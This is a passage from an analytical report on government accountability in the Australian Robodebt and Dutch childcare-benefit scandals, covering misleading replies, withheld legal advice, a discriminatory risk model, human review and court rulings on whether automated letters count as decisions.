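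Tudge wrote to Miller that a review had found some minor administrative errors but that the department had acted "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the Commission found these conclusions wrong and the letter misleading. The Commission also found that Tudge had sought the review so that he could tell Miller he was confident in the department.

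Miller was in the public gallery when Tudge gave evidence on 1 February 2023. Tudge said he had requested the investigation out of concern. When counsel suggested that the accuracy of the debts was a serious matter for the people affected, he replied that welfare compliance had to be done "sensitively and well". He also said he could not overturn the cabinet decisions behind the scheme. The Commission accepted that he believed this, but found that he could have looked into the problems and raised them with a more senior minister. After the Commission reported, Tudge denied that he had been indifferent and said it was standard practice to investigate every suicide linked to the benefits agency.

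In Tudge's defence, many ministers would have signed a letter of condolence without asking for any investigation. An adviser may also suggest a sentence because they assume the facts will support it. But the email gave officials the answer before they had started investigating. If they had found that the department had failed Cauzzo, they would have had to tell the minister's office that the letter could not include the sentence it wanted.

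An adviser, investigators and the minister himself all worked on the case behind this letter, so a rule that a person must read each letter and approve each reply would have changed nothing. It might have helped to require officials to establish the facts before anyone drafted the conclusion, and to have a reviewer outside the minister's office compare the two.

AI would make it easier to write a reply that starts from the conclusion. An official can tell a language model to write a sympathetic letter explaining that the department acted properly, and get a convincing one in seconds, whatever is in the file. If the official asked, the same model could read the whole file and list anything that contradicts the draft, including the note from September 2015, which would be fairly easy to find.

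The instruction given to a chatbot is also worth keeping. Tudge's adviser had put the request for an investigation in an email, which helped the Commission show why Tudge ordered it. If an adviser types the same request into a chatbot and the department keeps only the finished letter, a later inquiry may never find the request.

### Removing people and putting them back

The Commission found that "removing the human element" through the scheme's original automation was a key factor in the harm. Staff had previously reviewed discrepancies by hand. A staff member who looked at the student's file might have seen that he had started a course in January, or might have phoned his employer for the payslips. Under Robodebt he had to do that work himself, and the software could not assess whether he was able to.

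In February 2017 Human Services relaunched the scheme under a new name, and Tudge had the department add a manual step before the system used averaging to calculate a debt. Putting a human in the loop did not end averaging, which the department still used for between 52% and 66% of the debts it calculated each year from 2017–18 to 2019–20. Many of the people who handled the reviews were on short contracts or came from labour hire companies.

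The manual step may have prevented some bad debts, since staff could talk to the recipient and look at payslips. But when there were no payslips, staff were supposed to use the recipient's average income. Taking more care would not have fixed this, because the rule itself was wrong. An official who is allowed to use only standard lines has the same problem if the approved line is wrong.

### The recommendations

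The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) lists 57 recommendations, none of which concerns AI-drafted letters. The table shows those most relevant to how the departments handled warnings, each with a comparable step a correspondence unit could take.

| Failure | Recommendation | Comparable step for letters |
|---|---|---|
| Managers did not act on staff concerns | 13.2: better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond | Let drafters challenge a standard line, and record the policy team's answer |
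| Recipients struggled to understand or contest the calculation | 17.1: consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published rules | Tell correspondents how AI was used and how to have a person look again |
| Individual reviews could not stop a fault in the whole system | 17.2: consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Have outsiders check a sample of replies and of emails closed without one |
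| Human Services confined tribunal rulings to single cases | 20.1 to 20.4: identify important rulings, train lawyers to respect them, tell senior officials and publish them | When a complaint shows that a line is wrong, correct it and write to everyone who received it |
| Departments misled the Ombudsman | 21.1 to 21.4: a legal duty to assist investigations, stronger powers on visits, oversight by the department's lawyers and a log of communications | Keep the instructions, source passages and drafts so that an investigator can examine them |

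Recommendation 21.3 puts a department's lawyers in charge of overseeing its responses to the Ombudsman. This looks weak on its own, because the Commission found that Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, knew of internal legal advice the Ombudsman had asked for and took no steps to hand it over. The recommendation makes more sense alongside others meant to make government lawyers more independent.

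The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, some only in principle. In its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), published that November, it described recommendation 13.2 as implemented and 17.1 and 17.2 as ongoing. For 13.2, it had committed to having processes for gathering feedback from staff, but Taylor could already report problems to a supervisor, to a help desk and to Campbell by email. A better test than whether such processes exist would be how often a manager changes something because of what staff report.

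In its 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman had been carried out. Rules for automated decisions were taking longer. In her 11 March statement, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), independent MP Kate Chaney still called for stronger regulation.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, which became public nearly two and a half years later. It recommended investigations by several bodies, including the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and the agency that governs the public service, and all the investigations have finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

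The anti-corruption commission investigated six people, including Campbell, Musolino and Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services when cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 while the proposal for cabinet was being prepared, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission concluded that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it, but this finding did not address whether they did their jobs well. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Key admissions from its investigation can't be used in a criminal court.

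Tudge was not one of the six, and the anti-corruption commission examined only specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. These included the cabinet proposal and the Ombudsman's investigation, but not the letter to Miller or the standard lines. Tudge did have to explain the letter in public, with Miller present, and the Royal Commission passed judgement on it. In Bovens's terms, he gave an account to a forum, six years after the death of Miller's son. He had to do so because Robodebt became a national scandal, and few misleading letters will be publicly examined in this way.

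### How far the comparison holds

Robodebt's root fault was that the debts were unlawful. A clearer letter might have helped the student find the right payslips, but it could not have made averaging legal. Most of the harm came from the debts and the way the government collected them, so Robodebt does not show that AI-drafted letters would do nearly as much harm. The narrower lesson is that replies can stop letters from working as warnings, as happened when people repeatedly and correctly described the scheme's fault.

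A drafting tool would probably have repeated the false assurances. If Human Services had used briefing packs like those supplied to the British Department for Education's tool, the packs would have included the assurances of "no change" and "last resort" but not the legal advice that Social Services was withholding. An honest official could have checked every draft against the pack and still approved the false assurances.

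AI could make this worse by disguising the repetition. Journalists and campaigners could see in 2017 that Human Services kept giving the same answer. A language model can reword the same answer for every correspondent and mention details from each letter, so that each reply appears to have received individual attention. People who compared their replies might not realise that they contained the same evasion.

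AI drafting could also reduce the number of people who know enough to object, much as officials at the New Zealand ministry feared. Taylor understood the problem because she did the work. Kristin Lumley, an official at Social Services, had doubts about averaging from early 2017 and kept pressing colleagues about the Clayton Utz advice. But most officials who worked on Robodebt did not stop it, and those who objected failed, so human drafters are not necessarily a strong safeguard.

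AI's clearest benefit would be finding patterns. Software could group thousands of complaints by cause, match them to tribunal rulings and identify replies that ignore the main point. This would help a department that doesn't know about a fault, but it would have done much less at Human Services, which already had a list of cases and summaries of rulings. When an acting head of the department asked for legal advice on averaging in January 2017, Campbell told officials to stop working on the advice. Later that year, she decided that consultants should not deliver their nearly finished report on the scheme's problems.

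The same software would be more useful to an outside investigator. The Ombudsman seems not to have known about the tribunal's rulings in 2017 and relied on a letter from the department under investigation. An investigator who could search the complaints, the rulings and the department's replies together might have found that recipients, staff and a tribunal member had all identified the same fault. Such a search would require the department to keep those records and the law to let the investigator see them.

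## The Dutch childcare benefits inquiries: objections, courts and a misinformed parliament

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman, who is independent of the tax authority, told parliament that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly when it stopped their childcare allowance, a payment that covers part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. The families still waited until December 2019 for compensation. Tens of thousands of other parents also had to repay money they had already spent on childcare.

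The tax authority used a self-learning model to select some of these parents for checks, but people judged their files and wrote the letters and the answers to parliament. The affair matters for correspondence mainly because it shows what can happen after a department makes a mistake, in particular whether people who object get a proper second look and whether legislators who ask about it get the truth.

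*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) is the report of a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. The house had told the committee to concentrate on the people at the top. The committee left out junior officials and the use of nationality in risk profiles, so its report can't show how much harm the model did.

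### How a small error became a large debt

The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, paid the childcare allowance in advance, and parents had to pay a share of the costs themselves. If a parent couldn't show that she had paid her full share, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. It later did the same for paperwork errors, such as a missing signature.

Marseille, a law professor, gave the committee the example of a parent with a €10,000 allowance and a €100 error, which was 10% of her own share of the childcare costs. Her share was therefore €1,000, of which she could account for €900, and the childcare cost €11,000 in total. The table shows what she would repay under the strict reading and under three milder rules proposed at various times.

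| Rule | Calculation | She repays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading ("all or nothing") | She loses the whole allowance | €10,000 |
| Marseille's proportional rule | She can't account for 10% of her share, so she loses 10% of the allowance | €1,000 |
| Collect only the missing share | €1,000 − €900 | €100 |
| Base the allowance on the costs she paid | €10,000 − (10,000 ÷ 11,000 × €10,900) | €91 |

Parents with the lowest incomes generally received the highest allowances, so they faced the largest debts. The 232 families had to repay the allowance for 2012, 2013 and 2014. A family that had received €10,000 a year would owe €30,000.

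The law did not clearly require any of this. In 2009 the benefits office asked the state's lawyer whether it could cut the allowance to zero when a parent had paid no share. He advised it to lower the allowance instead and assess each case individually, though he thought the strict reading, under which the parent got nothing, was arguable. The office chose the strict reading without consulting ministers and relied on the courts to confirm it. In 2005 Parliament had made that reading easier to adopt by passing a law on allowances without a hardship clause, the kind of exception that Bovens and Zouridis had recommended for automated agencies.

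Some parents could not even repay in affordable instalments. If the office decided that a debt was due to "intent or gross negligence", it refused a personal payment plan and demanded the full amount in 24 equal monthly payments, which for a €30,000 debt meant €1,250 a month. If the parent fell behind, the office could seize a car or force the sale of a home. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label between 2012 and 2019, and the government later judged 94% of a sample of the labels unjustified by its current standards. The office could rarely justify the accusation, but the 94% includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, so some of those parents may have been at fault.

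In February 2016 an internal memo proposed giving the label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000. This would have let the office clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the proposal as something the office did, but the committee could not establish what happened to it.

### What the risk model scored

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2013 the benefits office used the model to choose which applications its staff should check. Developers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application or change with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between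 the family's home and the childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. A high score meant that the application resembled incorrect ones, not that it was fraudulent.

The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. One employee told the authority that the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff. The office said that staff checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that. If the employee meant 100 a month, about 1,200 applications a year went to staff, in a scheme with about 583,000 households.

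An official then looked at the parent's entries or contacted her, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. The office could withhold her payment in the meantime, and it usually asked for documents. If the official was satisfied, the office paid the allowance with any arrears.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not by itself produce a high one. The authority still found the indicator discriminatory and unnecessary. Nationality can affect a foreigner's entitlement because it affects their right to live in the country, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm its use only from March 2016 because the office had not documented earlier training of the model.

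### Was the manual review a real check?

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a summary of its research, describes a self-learning system with "no meaningful human oversight". Amnesty's main reason for this judgment is that the reviewers did not know why the model had selected a case.

Hiding the reason for a score has one advantage, because an official who saw that an applicant's nationality had raised it might treat her more harshly. Participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment were similarly more willing to accept a bad prediction about a teacher from a minority. The reviewers also had more than the score to work with, since they could read the application and ask for documents, and they could approve the payment.

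But a reviewer who knew only that a case was suspicious could not tell whether the suspicion made sense, or notice that the model kept selecting people who weren't Dutch. The standard reviewers applied made this worse. According to a 2013 proposal for a related fraud project, most parents and childminding agencies had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. If most files contain an error and one error is enough to lose the allowance, a careful reviewer will confirm most of the cases the model selects, even if it selected them for bad reasons. The office also had a financial reason to find errors, because it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by paying out less.

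Amnesty's conclusion is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody has published how often the reviewers cleared a parent whom the model had flagged. Triage of letters could have the same weakness as the Dutch checks if the rule for closing an email is very broad, because a reviewer who applies the rule correctly will still approve many wrong dismissals.

Amnesty also argues that the model created a "discriminatory loop", in which it learned from past decisions and flagged people without Dutch nationality even more often. The history of the indicator only weakly supports this. The office removed it in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, which would be surprising if the loop had kept getting stronger. However, this also means that the office removed the indicator for a statistical reason, not because an official had recognised it as discriminatory.

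### Harm from other causes

The strict reading of the law did the most damage to parents who had made a small mistake, and it applied no matter how the office had found them. Even if the model had been perfectly fair, some of them would still have owed €10,000 over a €100 mistake.

Group fraud investigations were another cause. In 2013, after a gang had claimed allowances in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria, the tax authority set up a team, CAF, to pursue organisers of fraud. When the team suspected a childcare provider, the benefits office could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Officials referred to an "80/20" approach, meaning that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, but had no data to support these figures. In 2015 senior officials noted that they should discuss the innocent 20% with politicians.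 The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of any such discussion.

The 232 families came from one of these investigations, which officials called CAF 11. They had used the same childminding agency, Dadim. Investigators had concluded, after consulting prosecutors, that the agency had not committed fraud, but the benefits office pursued the parents anyway.

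Shutting down the model would not have ended the discrimination either. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff had used nationality in searches for organised fraud. In two investigations, they had looked up every applicant of a particular nationality after a tip-off.

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair and does not attribute all the harm to it. Nobody has published an estimate of each cause's share, which would be hard to make because the causes could combine. For example, a parent might come under suspicion through the model or her childminder, lose her entire benefit because of a missing signature, and then be refused a payment plan because of the label. A department that finds a harmful AI-drafted letter should also look for separate causes, because replacing the model won't help the next reader if the standard line was wrong.

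### A parent objects

*Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) reports an investigation of the CAF 11 case for the National Ombudsman. Parents in the case lost their allowance partway through 2014. The benefits office asked them for evidence and, after they sent it, almost always confirmed its decision. It did not tell them which documents were missing or unsatisfactory, so they had a right to object but had to guess the reasons for the decision.

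The office then left some objections unprocessed for two years without telling parents about the delay, and it repeatedly asked for the same documents. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, the officials who handled objections were also not independent enough of those who had made the original decision.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the parents, complained to the ombudsman about the tax authority. He referred her to the authority's own complaints department, where the case stalled. When she returned to him in March 2016, he sent her to the same department again. He opened his own investigation that November and eventually helped the parents.

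On 8 March 2017, González Pérez won a case before the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. It held that the office had not taken the required care and had broken the rules on suspending payments. The office then invited her to a meeting to discuss what she understood would be a fair solution. Officials asked for more documents at the meeting and again in a letter in May, and she broke off the talks. She told the committee that the office did not carry out the ruling until December 2019.

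In another case, according to the Dutch tax publication Nextens, the office reclaimed a family's allowance for 2014 because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. The Council of State found that the family could not pay for September to December because the office had suddenly stopped the allowance.

Parents may also have gone to court without the full file. The committee found that openness and completeness did not guide ministries when they assembled files for court cases. In several instances, it found, officials withheld or delayed documents because of the legal or political outcome they wanted.

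The ombudsman recommended that every refusal state which documents are missing or inadequate. This also applies to AI-drafted replies, because the reader needs a fact from her own file, which a briefing pack doesn't contain. A language model with access to the file could name the missing document in seconds.

### Why the courts did not help

For years the Council of State upheld the strict reading. It considered the main parts of the rule mandatory under the law and did not test whether the result was proportionate. A parent who admitted the €100 error could therefore lose her case even if the judge understood exactly what had happened.

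These rulings also stopped ministers from being more lenient. In October 2012 officials warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, that parents who had used the childminding agency De Appelbloesem might have to repay as much as an average annual salary. He wanted to collect only the share they had not paid, and on 17 December he approved an offer to do so. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery in another case. In February his officials advised him that he had no legal alternative, and he gave in.

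The office had chosen the strict reading, asked the court to approve it and then treated that approval as a reason it could not change. Legal experts who gave evidence to the committee disagreed about how firmly the court's rulings bound the office. Marseille was convinced that the court would have accepted a proportional rule if the office had adopted one. Zijlstra, another law professor, thought the rulings left almost no room for leniency and that the court was unlikely to have changed course earlier. Scheltema, a former government adviser on administrative law, argued that the office should have reconsidered first, because it could see the consequences much better than a judge could.

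In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the strict reading. Parliament had not changed the relevant rules, so the court's new position supports Marseille's view that the law had always left some room for a less strict reading. But by then the ombudsman had reported, the press was covering the affair and ministers were preparing to change the policy themselves, so the court might not have ruled the same way in 2012.

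A right of appeal protects people only if someone hearing the appeal can correct the mistake. Here the parents didn't know the reason for the decision, the office reviewed its own work, and the court accepted the rule that caused the harm. A parent who won could not make the office help anyone else. The office had stopped the CAF 11 families' allowances as a group, but after the ombudsman's report it expected each family to apply for damages individually.

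### Letters to ministers and answers to parliament

Parents and legislators began raising the problem long before 2017. In 2010 the lower house passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies rather than from parents who had acted in good faith. Two ministers replied by letter in January 2011 that parents who felt cheated could hold their agency liable in a civil case. This was useless to parents who had used De Appelbloesem, because the agency had been bankrupt for six months. Weekers, who had co-signed the letter, told the committee he hadn't known about the bankruptcy.

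That reply was a wrong dismissal, although its legal advice may well have been accurate. Only someone who knew what had happened to one company could see that the reply was useless.

Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare policy, received several letters in 2013 and 2014 from affected parents and people writing for them, describing how much the parents had to repay. His officials told him that full recovery seemed a very severe punishment for parents who hadn't known the rules. He told the committee that he had been too busy designing a new system to look for a way to help the people already in trouble, so having a human read the letters was not enough to get them help.

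Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers in 2014, became suspicious and asked for a meeting about De Parel, another childcare provider. He made the mistake of asking only the team handling the case, whose work he doubted. The team described so much bad behaviour by parents that he stopped worrying and defended the policy in parliament. He later said his answers there were technically correct but that "the story isn't right".

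Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP whom González Pérez had contacted, asked in 2017 whether any parents had suffered unnecessarily great harm when the office abruptly stopped and reclaimed their allowances. Wiebes answered on 15 September that there was no sign of this, and that anyone who thought otherwise could apply for damages. Five weeks earlier, the ombudsman had reported that the office had put the families in serious financial difficulty. Wiebes later, under oath, called his answer incomprehensible, bewildering, wrong and idiotic.

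Wiebes's officials were meanwhile considering whether to apologise. Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017) is a note to him on the legal consequences of apologising to citizens, dated a week before his answer to Omtzigt. According to the committee, Wiebes did not object to apologies but wrote on a note that day that the government should not be "too humble". Officials then proposed apologising only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the allowance, and his successor, Menno Snel, agreed.

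MPs asked about the "intent or gross negligence" label in May 2018 and got a general answer. Snel himself received a detailed explanation, which shocked him, only in October 2019, after a parliamentary committee had insisted on more information. Ministers complained of a "clay layer" in the tax authority that stopped bad news from reaching the top. This explains some of the poor answers, but it is also convenient for ministers, and the committee noted that ministers had failed to ask whether the problem went beyond the cases in front of them.

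### The Palmen memo

The office's managers had a much better answer to Omtzigt's question six months before Wiebes gave his. In November 2016 they had asked Sandra Palmen, who coordinated the office's legal standards, to study the CAF 11 case. In her memo of 13 March 2017, she concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and advised it to uphold González Pérez's complaint, offer the parents compensation and reconsider its procedures. She also asked how objections could have gone unanswered for two years.

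The managers discussed the memo the next day, but only to decide which groups should deal with it. They did not follow its advice on compensation. The memo was not archived with the minutes of the meeting, as it should have been, and the notes that Wiebes and Snel received about the ombudsman's report did not mention it. The director, Blankestijn, told the committee that this was not strange, because he thought the office was already doing what Palmen and the ombudsman wanted. That is hard to accept, since both had recommended compensation and the office was refusing to offer it.

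On 5 June 2019 Snel received a set of factsheets, one of which drew on the memo. A later set left out the reference, and the committee could not find out who had removed it. The advisers the government appointed to recommend compensation never received the memo. Government auditors got it three days before they published their report in March 2020, and did not mention it.

Omtzigt asked for the memo on 15 October 2020. Parliament received it five days later without its most important passages. It got the full text on 4 December, after the committee had read the missing passages aloud at a public hearing. By then, almost three years and nine months had passed since Palmen wrote the memo.

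Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP, questioned both Palmen and Blankestijn at the hearings. Her party had campaigned for the parents and published a collection of their complaints in 2019, so she was not neutral. But the witnesses testified under oath, and her views don't affect the memo's dates or contents.

The government often justified withholding such papers by calling them officials' "personal policy views". The practice has a reasonable purpose, because officials may give blunter advice if they don't expect it to be published. The committee accepted this but found that ministries regularly applied the term too broadly. Palmen's memo was a legal assessment of what the office had already done, and parliament could hardly judge the office's conduct without it.

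If Wiebes's staff had used an AI drafting tool, it would probably have found the ombudsman's report, though not a memo missing from the archive. A simple check for contradictions would then have flagged the claim that there was no sign of harm.

The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also had difficulty getting accurate information from the tax authority. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's chair said that the tax authority had put it on the wrong track several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

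The benefits office had also assured the ombudsman that a second nationality was not a reason for selection. This was true, because the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. But the model did use whether someone was Dutch, so a reader could easily have wrongly concluded that nationality played no part in selection.

Even after the scandal was public, the Ministry of Finance left unanswered some of the questions that Omtzigt's party had asked about the regulator's report. Omtzigt noticed the omission, so the ministry wrote to parliament in January 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

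### Consequences and redress

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee reported. By then the government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. Amnesty International reported that by June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received €30,000 or more. It objected that the fixed sum took no account of individual circumstances or of discrimination. Officials already expected the process to last for years, so these figures don't show how many people are still waiting in 2026.

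Ministers ended the strict reading quickly once they decided to. Two junior ministers agreed on 9 October 2019 to develop a rule based on the costs a parent had actually paid, and it took effect 11 weeks later, on 25 December. The state's lawyer had recommended a similar rule ten years earlier. The mother with the €100 error would now owe roughly that amount instead of €10,000. In 2020 the office also began more generally to give parents a second chance to supply missing documents, as the ombudsman had said the law required.

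Wider reform has been slower. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") on 26 February 2024. The outgoing cabinet sent a first reaction in June, which recalled its predecessor's "deep sense of shame" but left the substance to the next cabinet (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024). In October, Stultiens reminded the prime minister of the inquiry's conclusion that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, and asked why the response was taking so long (*Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, 2024). The new cabinet gave its full reply on 5 December, more than nine months after the report was published (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024).

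### The Dutch and Australian affairs compared

Both governments were trying to save money on benefits, and both required people to produce old documents to disprove a debt. The table compares how the safeguards worked.

| Safeguard | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the person affected | Letters did not name the missing documents | Letters did not make the averaging clear |
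| Internal legal advice | Managers set aside the Palmen memo and ministers didn't see it | Officials withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a false assurance |
| Outside investigators | The tax authority gave the data protection authority false information | Officials misled the Ombudsman |
| Ombudsman's report | Identified unfair treatment, but ministers refused group compensation | Became part of the government's defence |
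| Successful challenges | The office did not carry out a 2017 ruling for over two years | The department confined tribunal rulings to single cases |
| Highest-level legal view | The top court upheld the strict reading until October 2019 | No court approved averaging, and the government retreated after two lawsuits |
| Human review | Officials checked the cases that the model selected | The department first removed the manual check, then restored it in part |

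The row on human review is the most relevant to AI. Australia's inquiry blamed much of the harm on the removal of people, but the Dutch office kept human reviewers, and they applied a rule that turned small errors into huge debts. Whether a person looks at a case seems to matter less than what that person knows and is allowed to do about it.

The two countries differed more in their courts. Australian recipients could win at the tribunal, but most Dutch parents who challenged the strict reading of the law in the top court lost. The Australian inquiry recommended publishing rulings and circulating them to officials. Before 2019, this would have done little for the Dutch parents and might even have discouraged them from appealing.

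The Dutch model and fraud investigators used nationality, while Robodebt's software compared only income figures. A discrimination audit could have caught part of the Dutch problem but would not have found the fault in Robodebt's averaging, which was an error of arithmetic and law.

We can't tell from either affair how often such failures happen, because we know about both only through inquiries into disasters. Suppose 80 of 100 agencies keep awkward legal advice from ministers, and two of the 100 cause a national scandal. Both scandals could easily come from the 80, and an investigator who looked only at those two agencies would find withheld advice each time, although 78 others withheld it without a scandal. Finding out whether withholding advice makes disaster more likely would require studying agencies that had no disaster, and few of those have had to hand over their emails.

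A single case can still disprove a general claim, such as a department's claim that its tool is safe because a person reviews the output and anyone who is unhappy can appeal. Those safeguards did not protect the Dutch parents, who also had an ombudsman who took their side and an MP who kept asking the right question.

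## What the law says about review, human involvement and responsibility

The Dutch parents could go to court because the benefits office had decided to stop their allowance, but a letter that only explains a policy contains no decision to appeal. Most rights to a review, a human check or an explanation apply only to decisions, and few statutes mention correspondence. What someone can do about an AI-drafted reply, or about an email that software sorted wrongly, therefore depends on general rules that differ from country to country.

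### When a letter counts as a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in late-payment interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the official who handled the request, discussed a lump sum with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich seems to have understood that the payment would settle everything, but Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office would still consider the interest.

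Celantano then keyed some details into a template, and software generated a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. It offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, almost A$318,000 less than the debt, and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already cancelled nearly all the interest and could not decide again.

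In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter, read naturally, offered to clear the whole debt. Two of them ruled against Pintarich anyway. They held that a decision generally requires a conclusion that somebody has reached through a mental process, and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

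Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano was doing his normal job and whether people outside the tax office would take the letter for a decision. He saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also found it artificial for the tax office to disown the part about interest while standing by the payment date in the same letter. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as more agencies automated their work.

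On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). A senator then told the tax commissioners that "people ought to be able to rely on correspondence" from government (Lian, *A bad look*). One commissioner promised steps to make automated letters reliable (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). Huggins thinks the court missed a chance to update the legal meaning of a decision.

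AI drafting makes Kerr's doubt more serious. Suppose the woman whose benefit stopped gets an AI-drafted letter saying her payments will resume. On the majority's reasoning, the department could argue that the official approved the draft without deciding anything. This argument would be stronger the less carefully the official had read the draft, so the department could benefit from its own failure to check. The argument has limits, because an official who reads and approves a draft has probably reached its conclusion, even if a model suggested it. The majority also expected an agency to produce evidence that nobody had reached the conclusion in its letter.

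In *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), a Canadian judge gave officials' thoughts much less weight. Immigration applicants wanted the court to see the working notes generated by Chinook, a tool officers use to process applications. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judge called an officer's thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to an assessment of the written reasons. He decided the case by comparing those reasons with the applicants' evidence. If a court took this approach to Pintarich's letter, Celantano's state of mind would hardly matter.

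Australia has since tried to ensure that a person is accountable for a computer's decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies that a computer needs express authority in legislation to make decisions under it. It also says the law should name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. *Automated decision-making* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) says the 2024 bill for a new review tribunal defined "decision maker" broadly, as a fallback where automation makes it unclear who decided. Neither reform would clearly have helped Pintarich, because Parliament had not authorised the letter software to decide anything and everyone knew which official had used it.

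The man who emailed the Foreign Office about his brother in a foreign jail received no letter at all. Two British cases might help him. In *Anufrijeva* (2003), the Home Office had refused a woman asylum in an internal note and let her benefits stop without telling her. The House of Lords held that the refusal had no legal effect until she was told. In *Abbasi* (2002), the family of a British man held at Guantánamo Bay wanted the Foreign Office to intervene. The Court of Appeal would not order it to, but held that its published policy entitled the detainee to expect that it would at least consider the request. If software marks the man's email as needing no reply, and a reviewer agrees without opening it, nobody has considered his request. He could have a good case if he found out what had happened.

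### Who bears the loss when a letter is wrong

Pintarich had argued only that the letter was a decision. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he also wanted to rely on contract or estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. He did, but the court held that it was too late, because the tax office might have called different evidence at trial. Even Kerr agreed, though he thought the new arguments had potential merit. The case therefore doesn't settle whether an Australian who relies on a wrong letter could win by arguing contract or estoppel.

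British courts can make a public body keep a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The promise must be clear and unqualified, and the person must have disclosed all relevant facts. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled patients that they could live in a particular home for as long as they chose. The Court of Appeal held that closing the home would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power, because the authority had no overriding reason to break the promise.

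Courts are less willing to hold a department to a mistake than to a promise. In *Begbie* (1999), which concerned letters about state-funded places at private schools, the Court of Appeal said that judges should be slow to bind a minister permanently to an error. Courts also cannot normally make a department meet an expectation if doing so would break the law. Pintarich might have done fairly well under these rules, since the tax office had a legal power to cancel interest and he had borrowed money because of its letter. The woman with the stopped benefit would do badly if the law gave her no entitlement, even if a letter had clearly told her that she qualified.

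She might still be able to keep money she had already received. In 2023 the High Court ruled against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) when it tried to recover more than £8,000 of Universal Credit from a woman known as K. The department had overpaid her by mistake and assured her, when she asked, that she was entitled to the money. The law allowed but did not require the department to recover the overpayment, so the judge could protect her expectation without ordering an unlawful payment.

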